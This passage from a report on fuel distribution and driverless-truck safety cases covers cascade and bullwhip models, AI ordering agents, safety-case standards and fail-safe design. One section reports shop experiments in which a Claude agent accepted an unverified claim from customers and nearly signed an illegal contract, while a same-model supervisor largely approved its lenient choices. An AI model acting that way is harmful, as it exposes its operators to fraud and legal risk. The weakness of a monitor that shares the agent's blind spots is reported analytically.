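The model leaves out the stocks, repair crews and alternative routes that real networks have. Its nodes fail as soon as they lose their partner or their connection. In reality, a tank terminal cut off from its pipeline can keep loading trucks until its tanks are empty, and German drivers could load at other depots when Oiltanking's loading racks stopped working.

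Later research on such models supports the objection. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), another paper with the same title, cites work by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin in which weaker coupling between the networks turned the abrupt collapse into a gradual one. According to the title of a 2017 study cited in the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), "reinforced nodes" can eradicate catastrophic collapse. A terminal with its own generator and a way to load trucks without the network would be a practical equivalent of a reinforced node.

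The model also omits how rerouting can make real cascades worse by shifting load onto other routes, which can then fill up or fail. Asahi's rivals, for example, ran short of capacity. The threshold of 2.4554 therefore can't be used to predict when a fuel network would collapse. The model is more useful as a warning that a system can lose many nodes and still work tolerably, then fail completely after losing a few more.

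### Orders that grow along the chain

An error can also spread without any equipment failing. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that families bought nappies at a fairly constant rate, while shops' orders to wholesalers varied much more and the orders reaching the company varied even more than that. They named this the bullwhip effect. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, discusses five causes: forecasting, delivery times, ordering in large batches, price promotions and expected shortages. A buyer that expects rationing may order more than it needs, which misleads the supplier about demand.

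Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much variation the first two causes add. In their model, a retailer forecasts daily sales as the average of the last p days and aims to have enough stock, including goods on the way, to cover the lead time of L days between ordering and delivery.

Each day the retailer orders what it has just sold, plus any change in its target stock. The latest day's sales replace the oldest day's in the average, so the target changes by L/p times the difference between the two. This gives

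order = (1 + L/p) × latest sales − (L/p) × sales p days earlier.

Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average. If sales on different days are independent, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of the sales is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This is a minimum, because a safety stock that the retailer also adjusts to recent sales can add more variation. With a lead time of two days and a five-day average, the ratio is 2.12. If three stages in a row follow the same rule, each forecasting from the orders it receives, the variance grows by a factor of about 9.5, so the typical swing in orders is about three times the swing in sales. Conventional software following a sensible rule can produce this effect without any stage making a mistake.

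Sharing the retailer's sales data reduces amplification because every stage can forecast from what customers bought instead of from its neighbour's orders. The lead times add up along the chain, but the ratios no longer multiply. With the same numbers, the third stage has a total lead time of six days and a ratio of 6.28, a third lower than without sharing. Some amplification remains because every stage still adjusts its target to recent sales.

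In this example, a longer average works better than sharing data. With a ten-day average and no sharing, the ratio is 1.48 per stage and about 3.2 over three stages. However, a longer average responds more slowly to real changes in demand.

Fuel distribution is already partly protected because dispatch software often reads station tanks directly, so it works from shared data. But a false reading can then reach ordering, dispatch and the terminal at the same time, with no independent figure to check it against.

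### Language models as stock managers

Researchers have begun to replace ordering rules with agents, programs in which a large language model chooses each action. Many of their studies use the beer game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next stage up. The players pay for unsold stock and for late orders. Deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

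Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave AI agents all four roles in a supply chain game and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students playing under the same conditions. With standard settings, costs were 33 per cent lower than the student teams' with GPT-5 mini and 77 per cent lower with Qwen-3 4B. The best arrangement, with shared data and limits on orders, cut costs by up to 80 per cent.

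The averages hide large differences between runs of the same 25-week game:

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the average. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average and much more than the students' average.

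Long and colleagues call this instability "agent bullwhip". Given identical customer demand, an agent ordered different amounts in different runs, and the differences were larger closer to the factory and grew over the weeks. They appeared even when customers bought four units every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, which suggests that the ordering policy was faulty and the problem was not just random noise. The agents overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods already on the way.

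Limiting each agent's orders to a fixed budget cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling every agent the current customer demand also lowered costs, but the stronger models did worse when they were also given five weeks of history and analysis than with the current figure alone.

Extra training on simulated supply chains worked best when one shared model learned from all four roles. When a separate model was trained for each role on that role's costs alone, the variation fell only slightly and the extreme orders remained. This is a problem for real supply chains because independent firms may be unwilling to share their costs.

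In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues ran the game with DeepSeek and GPT agents and random demand of zero to eight units. Order variance rose by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain, and models built for step-by-step reasoning did little better on this measure than ordinary ones. Sharing inventory data lowered the variance in all four set-ups. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an older experiment on people in which sharing also reduced the amplification but did not eliminate it.

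A simple rule that tracked recent demand produced no statistically significant amplification in Jiang and colleagues' tests. This may not contradict the formula from 2000, because their rule also capped each order, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that amplification was absent. The researchers counted the agents' poor ordering as a success because they wanted agents that behave like people, but the rule would be a better choice for a company choosing ordering software.

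Other experiments involve one order for a single selling period. The best quantity depends on whether running out costs more than having stock left over. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found that three language models generally ordered too close to average demand, as people do. In one case the error was 70 per cent larger than the human benchmark. An agent ordering fuel with this bias would hold too little stock where running out is expensive.

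*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models in five stock-ordering environments and found similar biases in most of the models. GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini 2.5 largely avoided the bias in the single-order task but did poorly on order amplification, so good performance on a single order is weak evidence of good performance across a whole supply chain.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in a harder simulation, in which one agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. Deliveries to the warehouse take three days, each visit to a machine costs money, and unsold food expires. The researchers based demand on sales records for about 220,000 items but chose customers' sensitivity to price themselves. Four of the five agents, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, earned less than a conventional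 stock-control rule. They had trouble choosing feasible actions, managing the stock they had committed to, and using feedback to make better decisions.

The choice of baseline explains much of the difference between these results. Agents can beat students at the beer game, but a company would use them to replace ordering software, and the conventional rule in that software is still hard to beat.

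Agents running real shops encounter people who mislead them. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for about a month, and the shop lost money. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes later shops with newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the agent still accepted a false claim about a staff vote without evidence and was ready to sign an illegal contract for onions until an employee objected.

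Anthropic also added a second agent to supervise the first. The supervisor approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic noted that both agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. A human still had to approve purchases, so the shops do not show what the agent would have bought on its own.

In one run of an older simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet badly misread its own situation. It could not stock its machine, declared the business closed and sent increasingly urgent emails about the fees the simulation kept charging. Newer models run a shop far better, and none of these experiments involved fuel, but a false belief about stock would matter more at a fuel terminal than at a vending machine.

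### A hypothetical false demand signal

This invented scenario uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. One automated terminal supplies a region's 300 filling stations. Each station sells 10,000 litres a day and starts with 30,000 litres, or three days' stock. A truck carries 30,000 litres, so the stations need 100 loads a day, and the terminal and trucks can manage 120.

One morning a software fault doubles the sales figures from 60 of the stations. The ordering software uses the rule described earlier, with a two-day lead time and a five-day average. For each affected station it orders 1.4 × 20,000 − 0.4 × 10,000 = 24,000 litres instead of 10,000. Orders for those stations rise from 20 loads a day to 48, bringing the total to 128, eight more than the system can deliver.

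The dispatch software gives priority to the stations it expects to run out first, so all 48 loads go to the 60 stations with false figures. The other 240 need 80 loads and get 72. If the software spreads the shortage evenly, the stock at each of these stations falls by 1,000 litres a day and would last a month, which would give staff plenty of time to find the fault.

The same shortage is more dangerous if it falls on the same stations every day. Eight loads cover the daily sales of 24 stations, which run dry after three days if they get nothing. Meanwhile, the tanks at the 60 favoured stations fill up, and trucks arrive but can't unload. A human driver would phone the dispatcher, which might reveal the fault, but a driverless tanker would report the full tank only if its developer had planned for that case.

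If news of the 24 empty stations spreads and everyone in the region buys twice as much fuel, a station with three days' stock and no deliveries runs out in 36 hours. If the terminal runs at its limit and shares the fuel evenly, each station receives 12,000 litres a day, sells 20,000 and runs out in three and three-quarter days. With the same deliveries but a 40 per cent rise in buying, as happened in five states during the Colonial shutdown, the stock lasts 15 days. How much extra people buy therefore matters far more than the original error.

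By this stage, correcting the false figures would not end the shortage, because sales really have doubled. The ordering software requests 240 loads a day, twice what the terminal can supply. When sales return to normal, it orders too little, only 6,000 litres a day per station for up to five days, although the terminal would still have earlier orders to fill.

| Step | Effect of stock | Precedent |
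|---|---|---|
| False data enters the system | None | Partial: Buncefield's stuck gauge gave a false tank level, not a false sales figure |
| Ordering software enlarges the error | None | Order amplification is well known in other goods |
| Dispatch sends trucks to the wrong stations | Absorbs the error for up to a month if the shortage is spread evenly | None in the cases cited |
| Some stations run dry and drivers rush to buy | Lasts 36 hours without deliveries if buying doubles | Colonial, with a smaller rise in buying |
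| The terminal can't meet the orders | Lasts 3.75 days at full output | Partial: Asahi's rivals reached their limits |
| Orders fall too far afterwards | Refilling may slow | None cited for fuel, but the formula predicts it |

Each step is plausible, but no case cited here includes the whole sequence, and its probability is unknown. The sequence also requires several conditions at once: a fault that lasts for days, a fleet with little spare capacity, dispatch software that underserves the same stations, and a public that notices.

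Two simple checks would stop the sequence early. First, software could compare reported sales with the fall in each tank, and at the 60 stations the two figures would differ by half. This check would fail if both figures came from the same faulty gauge. Second, each station's order could be limited to 20 per cent above normal, similar to the budget limit in the beer game. This would hold the total to 104 loads, which the terminal can supply. But it would also leave a town short of fuel when it needed twice as much, for example before a hurricane, so someone would need the authority to lift the limit.

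## Safety cases for driverless trucks and why they are hard to complete

Truck developers can't wait for 200 million miles without a fatal crash before they remove the driver, so they rely on a safety case built from tests, analysis and design. British regulators have required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms for decades.

### One branch worked through

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the truck can drive from Dallas to Houston with acceptable risk". The developer then explains why several smaller claims together establish this one, and supports the smallest claims with evidence such as test results. The developer also makes assumptions, and a claim can fail if one is wrong.

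The table breaks down the claim that a truck reaches a safe stop after losing its forward lidar at 65 miles an hour. The example is invented and does not come from any company's safety case.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The truck detects the loss within half a second | Track tests in which engineers disconnect or cover the lidar | Real failures resemble the ones they tried |
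| Cameras and radar still detect obstacles far enough ahead | Recorded drives replayed without the lidar data | Whatever disabled the lidar left them working |
| The truck can reach a suitable stopping place | Simulated failures along the whole route | The map shows the shoulders correctly, and they are clear |
| Brakes, steering and computers keep working | Failure rates of the parts and tests of the spares | Main and spare systems share no weak point |
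| Other drivers notice the stopped truck | Tests of lights and beacons in the dark and in rain | Help arrives before the batteries run down |

The second claim depends on detection and stopping distances. Suppose cameras and radar alone reliably detect a stationary car at 120 metres. A truck braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 106 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour, and it travels about 15 more if its software takes half a second to react, which leaves no margin. At 45 miles an hour the total falls to about 60 metres, so the truck should slow down as soon as it loses the lidar. But a truck that slows sharply on a motorway may be hit from behind, so the developer must add a claim about that risk too.

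Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) explains that in supervised trucks, a human operator takes over when a system appears faulty. Before its closed-course runs with no one aboard in October 2025, Waabi had to add software that monitors the truck for faults and chooses the fallback. It also fitted backup power, computing, steering and braking systems to a few development trucks, because manufacturers' trucks with built-in backups did not yet have all the necessary approvals. Evidence from the modified trucks won't automatically apply to the factory-built ones, whose backup systems may fail differently.

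### Standards and Aurora's framework

ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety, covers faults in electrical and electronic equipment, such as a lidar that stops working. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in situations where they could occur, and whether the driver or other people could avoid the harm. Higher ratings require stricter design and testing. With no driver to avoid the harm, a hazard may need a higher rating than it would in an ordinary truck.

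ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a lidar works as built but misses a car hidden by spray from a wet road. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, then use analysis and testing to find the unknown hazards and reduce the known ones. The Uber and Cruise crashes fall largely under this standard because the equipment worked as built.

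UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. Its principal author was Koopman, who later analysed the Cruise crash. The standard lists topics and known mistakes that a developer must address or give a reason for not addressing. It requires an independent assessment but sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. Developers must also choose what to measure after launch to detect false claims in the safety case. US federal law does not require truck developers to follow any of these standards.

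Aurora published its own framework in 2021. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The vehicle is proficient in normal driving.
- It is fail-safe when something breaks.
- The company keeps improving it by finding and fixing safety problems.
- It is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

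The lost lidar belongs mainly under the second claim. Outsiders can use the framework to look for missing topics, but Aurora published the claims without the full evidence behind them. The company finished its first driverless safety case before its 2025 launch, according to The Robot Report's *Aurora begins driverless commercial trucking in Texas* (2025). Aurora has since added night driving, longer routes and a new series of trucks. Each change required new evidence and a check that the old evidence still applied.

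### The UN regulation on automated driving

The United Nations' first worldwide rules on automated driving are based on the safety case instead of a single performance measure that every vehicle must meet (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Governments approved two matching texts on 24 June 2026. The first, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, accept one another's vehicle approvals. The second, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a page that collects UN session reports, lists 12 parties that voted for the second text and three that abstained.

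Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. A UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027 (The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The regulation covers goods vehicles as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

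The UN rules impose nothing on a truck running between Dallas and Houston, because the United States has not written them into its own law. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the global text is not binding on a country until it does so. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

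Where the rules do apply, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes caused by drunk and exhausted drivers. The manufacturer also needs audited company procedures for finding and controlling risks, known as a safety management system, and must report on safety after launch.

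Tests must cover normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures of the system itself. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes clauses that require "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions and leave the manufacturer to explain its metrics and targets. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and it overstates the change when it says miles driven are not evidence, because the clauses it quotes include real-world testing alongside simulation and track tests.

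Governments are still working out how to apply the text. A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements had no matching assessment method and some assessments had no matching requirement. Another paper listed open questions about the "mitigated risk condition", the UN group's counterpart to the minimal risk condition, including how to define it and what should happen after a vehicle reaches it. Guidance on how to structure a safety case was on the agenda for a UN meeting in mid-November, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The international motoring federation, FIA, welcomed the rules in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them a beginning and not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

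### Hazards nobody listed

A developer can't give evidence about a danger that nobody has thought of. For example, Cruise's software had a rule for what to do after a collision, but the rule did not cover a person trapped under the car.

One systematic way for engineers to search for such gaps is to take every command the system can issue and ask what would happen if it came too early, too late, for too long or not at all. For steering, this should lead them to consider an old command carried out late, as happened in the TuSimple crash. Developers can also use the lists in UL 4600 to remind themselves of mistakes that others have made. Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to generate test situations from recorded data, from expert knowledge and by random variation, so that the limits of any one source matter less.

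These methods find many hazards, but none can show that the list is complete. A high coverage score can't show this either, because it measures only how much of a described set of conditions has been tested. If the description of the Dallas–Houston route leaves out a trailer fire that fills both sides of the highway with smoke, the score can reach its target without any tests in smoke. Monitoring after launch may reveal the gap, but perhaps only through an accident.

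### Learned models and software updates

An engineer can specify a brake valve by stating how far it must open at a given pressure. No comparable specification exists for recognising a pedestrian, who may be crouching, carrying a mattress or half hidden by a barrier, so engineers can only test recognition on examples.

A safety case is harder to complete when a single model does everything from perception to decision-making. In October Japan asked the UN working group to consider separate provisions for these "end-to-end" systems. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns in its paper that it is hard to see how the model makes decisions, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. With such a model, engineers in the sensor example could no longer test detection and route planning as separate claims.

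Developers can reduce the problem by surrounding a learned model with conventional checks. Aurora combines learned models with what it calls guardrails, which are meant to enforce rules such as yielding to emergency vehicles. The company says this approach helped it complete its safety case, according to The Robot Report. A guardrail lets engineers prove that the truck will yield once it has recognised an ambulance, but they still have to rely on testing for evidence that it will recognise one.

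A software update can undermine sound test results from earlier versions. When engineers change a rule in conventional code, they can often trace which functions use it and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining a learned model, however, may change its behaviour in any situation, including those the new data did not cover. A developer can rerun the old tests in simulation within days, but the earlier version drove the real road miles, and how far they count as evidence for the new one is a matter of judgement.

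The UN rules partly address this by assuming that vehicles do not learn while driving, so the model on the road should be the one the manufacturer tested. The Netherlands has proposed also auditing how a company manages its data, training and changes, partly to avoid re-approving every model update. That would be practical for companies that release software every few weeks, but a well-run process can still produce a bad model, so the audits would need to be combined with tests of the updated vehicle.

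### Rare events and shared causes

Some dangerous events are so rare that a developer may never see one in testing. A common solution is to divide the event into parts that happen more often, estimate the probability of each part from measurements, and multiply the probabilities. Kelly Smith, writing for Kodiak, presents the company's probabilistic risk assessment as a way to deal with situations that may occur once in a lifetime of driving. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Kodiak also uses the assessment to estimate how often its system would have collisions of different severities.

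The multiplication is only valid if engineers account for the ways in which the parts can fail together. Suppose that two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the truck needs them. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is

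(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051.

That is about 5 in 100,000, or fifty times worse. Almost all of this risk comes from the shared cause, so the usual ways of adding reliability help less than expected. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable would reduce the risk about tenfold, whereas the same improvement to independent safeguards would reduce it a hundredfold. Adding a third safeguard exposed to the same cause would hardly help. Cutting the shared portion from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce the risk nearly fivefold.

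Suppose a truck loses its main sensor once every 100,000 miles and then needs at least one of the two safeguards to stop safely. Aurora's planned 30,000 trucks, driving 6.75 billion miles a year, would lose the sensor 67,500 times a year. Both safeguards would fail together about once in 15 years if they were independent, but three or four times a year with the 5 per cent shared cause.

On a truck, the shared cause might be a power supply, a software update, road salt on every lens or a technician who miscalibrates all the sensors. At Buncefield, the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. Good designs use separate power supplies and sensors that work on different physical principles. Engineers can then cause faults deliberately to see what else stops working.

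The 5 per cent is harder to establish than the failure rate of either safeguard. Engineers usually estimate it from experience with similar equipment, and there is little such experience for driverless trucks. By the rule of three, showing that the safeguards fail together less than 5 times in 100,000 demands would take 60,000 demands without a double failure. A simulator could run that many, but it would include only the shared causes of failure that engineers had put into it.

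Measures that warn of a crash provide some further evidence. The European Commission tested two of them on American recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. These are good scores, but crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that most alarms from either measure would be false. The recordings also cover only human drivers, and automated trucks may crash in other ways.

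### Hazards beyond the truck

A driverless truck may depend on remote staff, a map and a mobile network, none of which its maker fully controls. The best answer is to design the truck so that losing them cannot make it unsafe. Waabi takes this position. It says delays and outages make remote systems unsuitable for real-time control or any safety-critical task, though its staff can send high-level instructions, such as a new route.

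This means the safety argument for steering and braking doesn't depend on the network, but the argument for what happens afterwards still does. A truck stopped on a narrow shoulder without a connection can't report that it is there. Britain has suggested that the UN group consider requirements for how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support does not arrive.

Regulation 185 also requires vehicles to allow remote termination, which disables automated driving until someone restores the authorisation. This is useful if a developer discovers a dangerous fault, but the same channel could stop many trucks by mistake, much as an unauthorised command may have done in Wuhan. The safety case should therefore cover the limits on its use.

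Even a complete safety case for one truck may leave out the main danger from a fleet. Each truck may be very likely to reach a shoulder, but if a storm stops fifty at once, the shoulder may have room for only a few. A developer can add claims about the whole fleet, for example that no single event will leave more than a stated number of trucks in live lanes. Aurora's framework could include such claims because it covers the company as well as the vehicle. They would need different evidence, from exercises with remote staff and surveys of stopping places.

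Supply chains are harder to include because no truck developer controls them. A developer can't promise that a shop will have food if the fleet stands idle for a week, but it could tell its customers how long a safety stoppage might last, so that they can decide how much stock or spare transport to keep. For a driverless fuel tanker, the developer's safety case would also have to be consistent with the tank terminal's. If the truck's engineers assume that terminal staff will earth the vehicle, and the terminal's engineers assume that the truck will do it, both cases can look complete even though nobody will earth it.

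It can also be unclear which company is responsible when one builds the truck and another supplies its driving system. Kodiak's system runs on Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, according to the plan for emergency crews that Kodiak AI filed with the Texas police. Britain has considered whether regulators could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeating the assessment for each model. But its paper on GlobalAutoRegs noted that the requirements are hard to divide, suppliers might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

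### Kodiak's 93 and 96 per cent

Kodiak AI (2026) reports its progress through an Autonomy Readiness Measure, the percentage of claims and evidence in its safety case that are "materially complete". Kodiak put the measure for highway trucks at 78 per cent in November 2025, 84 per cent by February, 91 by July and 93 at the end of August. FleetOwner reported that the company announced 96 per cent on 6 October. Kodiak keeps a separate safety case for each operating environment, and its measure for industrial work such as sand hauling is at 100 per cent.

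The measure tracks finished work, not the probability that a trip will be safe or how safe the trucks are compared with a human driver. Kodiak decides when an item is materially complete, and in its announcement it did not give the number of claims or say whether important ones count for more. If the case had 500 items of equal weight, 20 would remain at 96 per cent. Those 20 could all be minor documents, or include the only test of whether the truck stops safely after losing its lidar.

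Kodiak said in September that the remaining work was mostly final engineering verification and validation, meaning checks that the truck meets its requirements and that the requirements are adequate for the road. If the truck fails a check, engineers may have to change a design and repeat tests they had counted as complete. The last four points could therefore take much longer than an earlier four. At the average pace since November 2025, they would take until late December. Aurora's experience is a reason for caution about that date, since in October 2024 it postponed its own driverless launch from the end of that year to the following April.

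The reported figure has risen in every update, which may reflect good planning. But a team that looks hard for new hazards should sometimes find one, and each new hazard adds unfinished items, which can lower the percentage. Kodiak could make the measure more informative by also publishing how many claims it has added, reopened or withdrawn.

The measure is still useful for managing a launch, because it ties the launch date to a list of tasks. Kodiak's safety director also said the company continually checks whether the assumptions behind its argument still hold. FleetOwner noted that the safety work would continue after the measure reached 100 per cent.

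### What outsiders have checked

A developer that judges its own safety case has a strong financial reason to find it convincing. Outside review is the obvious remedy, but trucking has had little of it so far. Gatik, which develops self-driving delivery trucks, announced in April 2025 that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had successfully reviewed its safety case and functional safety. Gatik believed the assessment was the first of its kind, according to The Robot Report.

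Before its launch, Aurora briefed the NTSB, NHTSA, the federal trucking regulator, three Texas agencies and local police. Officials can ask questions at a briefing, but it is much weaker than a review in which they can inspect test data and demand more. Aurora also released a safety report describing its operating conditions, cybersecurity and remote assistance. The public can read this report, Aurora's framework and Kodiak's instructions for emergency crews, but not the test results that would show whether the most important claims are true.

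Companies can legitimately keep parts of a safety case private, because publishing all of it would help competitors and possibly attackers. An assessor could examine the full case in confidence and publish the scope of the review, the objections and the developer's answers.

The assessor would also need a sound method. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) notes that developers have put considerable effort into building safety cases, while systematic ways of evaluating them "remain underdeveloped". It proposes comparing a company's argument with cases that other experts have already reviewed, then judging the quality of the evidence separately. The comparison should quickly expose missing branches of the argument, but it could also lead assessors to accept a familiar-looking argument too easily, particularly if the reviewed case has the same gap.

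### Critics and defenders

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what people already believe. An engineer who has to show that a truck is safe will tend to collect successful tests. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

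The loss of a British Nimrod patrol plane supports her concern. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the plane's safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people preparing the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork. The contractor had left many hazards open or unclassified when it presented the task as finished.

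Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, so that the people operating the equipment could understand and use them. An earlier British inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire, which killed 167 people, had recommended safety cases because detailed rules allowed companies to comply without thinking about their own hazards. This argument is strong for driverless trucks because regulators don't yet know enough about the technology to write a full set of detailed rules.

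Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who work on safety arguments, have proposed a method to address the criticism that safety cases are biased. Reviewers record in the safety case each reason why a claim might be false, and the developer must resolve it or justify leaving it open.

Outside review would improve a truck developer's safety case if the reviewers had the time and authority to look for real failures. To test how a truck handles the loss of its lidar, for example, the developer could give an outside team a truck and a test track for a month and ask them to find a fault that leaves the truck stopped in a live lane.

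## Fail-safe requirements for trucks and fuel plant

When a truck develops a fault, its driver can carry on more slowly, take the next exit, pull onto the shoulder or, as a last resort, stop in the lane. Engineers have to build these options into a driverless truck, and each option depends on different equipment still working.

### Four responses to a fault in a truck

The times below are illustrative and assume a truck at 65 miles an hour. The truck either slows to 45 to reach an exit five miles away, brakes gently onto a shoulder, or brakes hard in its lane.

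| Response | How long the equipment must keep working | What the truck needs | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ability | The rest of the trip | Everything the route requires, perhaps at lower speed | A second fault |
| Leave the motorway | About 7 minutes | Engine, brakes, steering, and sensors that can handle a junction | Slow travel among fast traffic |
| Stop on the shoulder | About half a minute | Brakes, steering and a view of the next lane | Passing traffic |
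| Stop in the lane | About 7 seconds | Brakes, and steering on a bend | Traffic from behind |

The responses lower in the table demand less of the equipment but leave the truck in a worse place. If the truck's backup systems fail once in 10,000 hours of use, the chance of a failure during the seven minutes to the exit is about 1 in 90,000, so the truck should usually keep going. It should stop sooner if the first fault could also disable the backup, as an air leak or an overheating cabinet might.

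Heavy trucks already have fail-safe brakes. Air pressure holds back strong springs, and if the pressure drops, the springs apply the brakes. But they do so wherever the truck is. To reach a shoulder after a fault, the truck needs brakes that can still be controlled. In an ordinary truck, the driver can control them with the pedal, which opens air valves directly. A driverless truck instead needs a second electronic brake controller with its own wiring and air supply.

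If power steering fails, a driver can still turn the wheel by force. A driverless truck needs a second steering motor with separate power and control. If both motors fail, the truck can only brake in a straight line, which takes it out of its lane on a bend. The 2024 international standard ISO 23793-1 therefore treats a straight stop and an in-lane stop as different manoeuvres.

The backups need two electrical supplies, each with its own battery, and a way to isolate a short circuit before it drains both. The batteries must also run the lights and the radio link after the truck has stopped.

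The backup computer needs its own connections to enough sensors to follow the lane, check for vehicles alongside and find the shoulder, but it does not need to be able to finish the trip. Simpler, separately written software helps, because a backup running the same program would probably repeat the same mistake. The truck also needs a way to tell which computer is wrong when two disagree, so designers add self-checks or a third computer and take a majority vote.

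American rules only partly cover fail-safe design in trucks. A federal brake standard covers stopping after a leak in the air system, and Texas requires a driverless truck to reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. Neither rule requires a second steering motor or computer. Developers have good reasons to fit them under ISO 26262, but that standard is voluntary in the United States.

### After the truck has stopped

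A minimal risk condition describes the vehicle, not where it stops, and some of the stopped cars in Tandon and colleagues' 2026 collection caused trouble because of where they stopped. The danger from a stopped truck also grows with time. A stop that is acceptable for five minutes may not be acceptable for the three hours a heavy tow vehicle takes to arrive, so the recovery plan is part of the fallback.

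Restarting safely can be as difficult as stopping. The causes of a stop that Kröger and Brettin listed in 2026 need more than one restart rule. A truck that stopped because heavy rain blinded its lidar could reasonably continue once the rain eased and the sensor passed a check. After a collision, or a fault in the brakes or steering, it should stay put until someone has inspected it. Cruise's car lacked such a rule and moved off again with a pedestrian underneath.

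Fuel plants commonly use a latch. Once a safety device has shut a valve, the valve stays shut until a person resets it, even if the reading returns to normal. A truck could work the same way, with an outside switch that lets a mechanic or police officer lock the truck in place. Such a switch would have protected the two mine workers who went to board haul trucks that were about to restart.

A remote driver could move some stopped trucks. But under the limit Brettin and colleagues proposed for remote driving, a truck that stopped because its backup brakes had failed would have to wait for a recovery crew.

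Even a truck with no faults needs a large gap in traffic to rejoin a motorway from a stop. If it accelerates at an average of 0.4 metres per second squared, it takes about a minute and 750 metres to reach 55 miles an hour. Restarting from a narrow shoulder at a busy time may be more dangerous than waiting for a police escort.

### The warning-triangle rule

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) requires the driver of a truck stopped on a road or shoulder to switch on the hazard lights and set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, within ten minutes. A truck with an empty cab has nobody to do this. On a divided highway, all three triangles go behind the truck, the furthest 200 feet back. Near a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver may have to place one up to 500 feet away.

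In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which then had a trucking programme, asked for permission to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead. They wanted the permission to cover other companies with driverless trucks and "any configuration of similar effectiveness". Of 51 public comments, 25 supported the request and 25 raised concerns.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) examined in detail two 2022 studies submitted by Waymo and Aurora. Virginia Tech's transportation institute ran Waymo's study, in which 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a test track. Aurora ran its own on Interstate 45 in Texas, where sensors on a parked truck recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Overall, slightly more vehicles responded to the warning beacons than to warning triangles.

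FMCSA refused the request in December 2024, mainly for these reasons:

- The companies had not defined the beacons precisely enough for the agency to check compliance.
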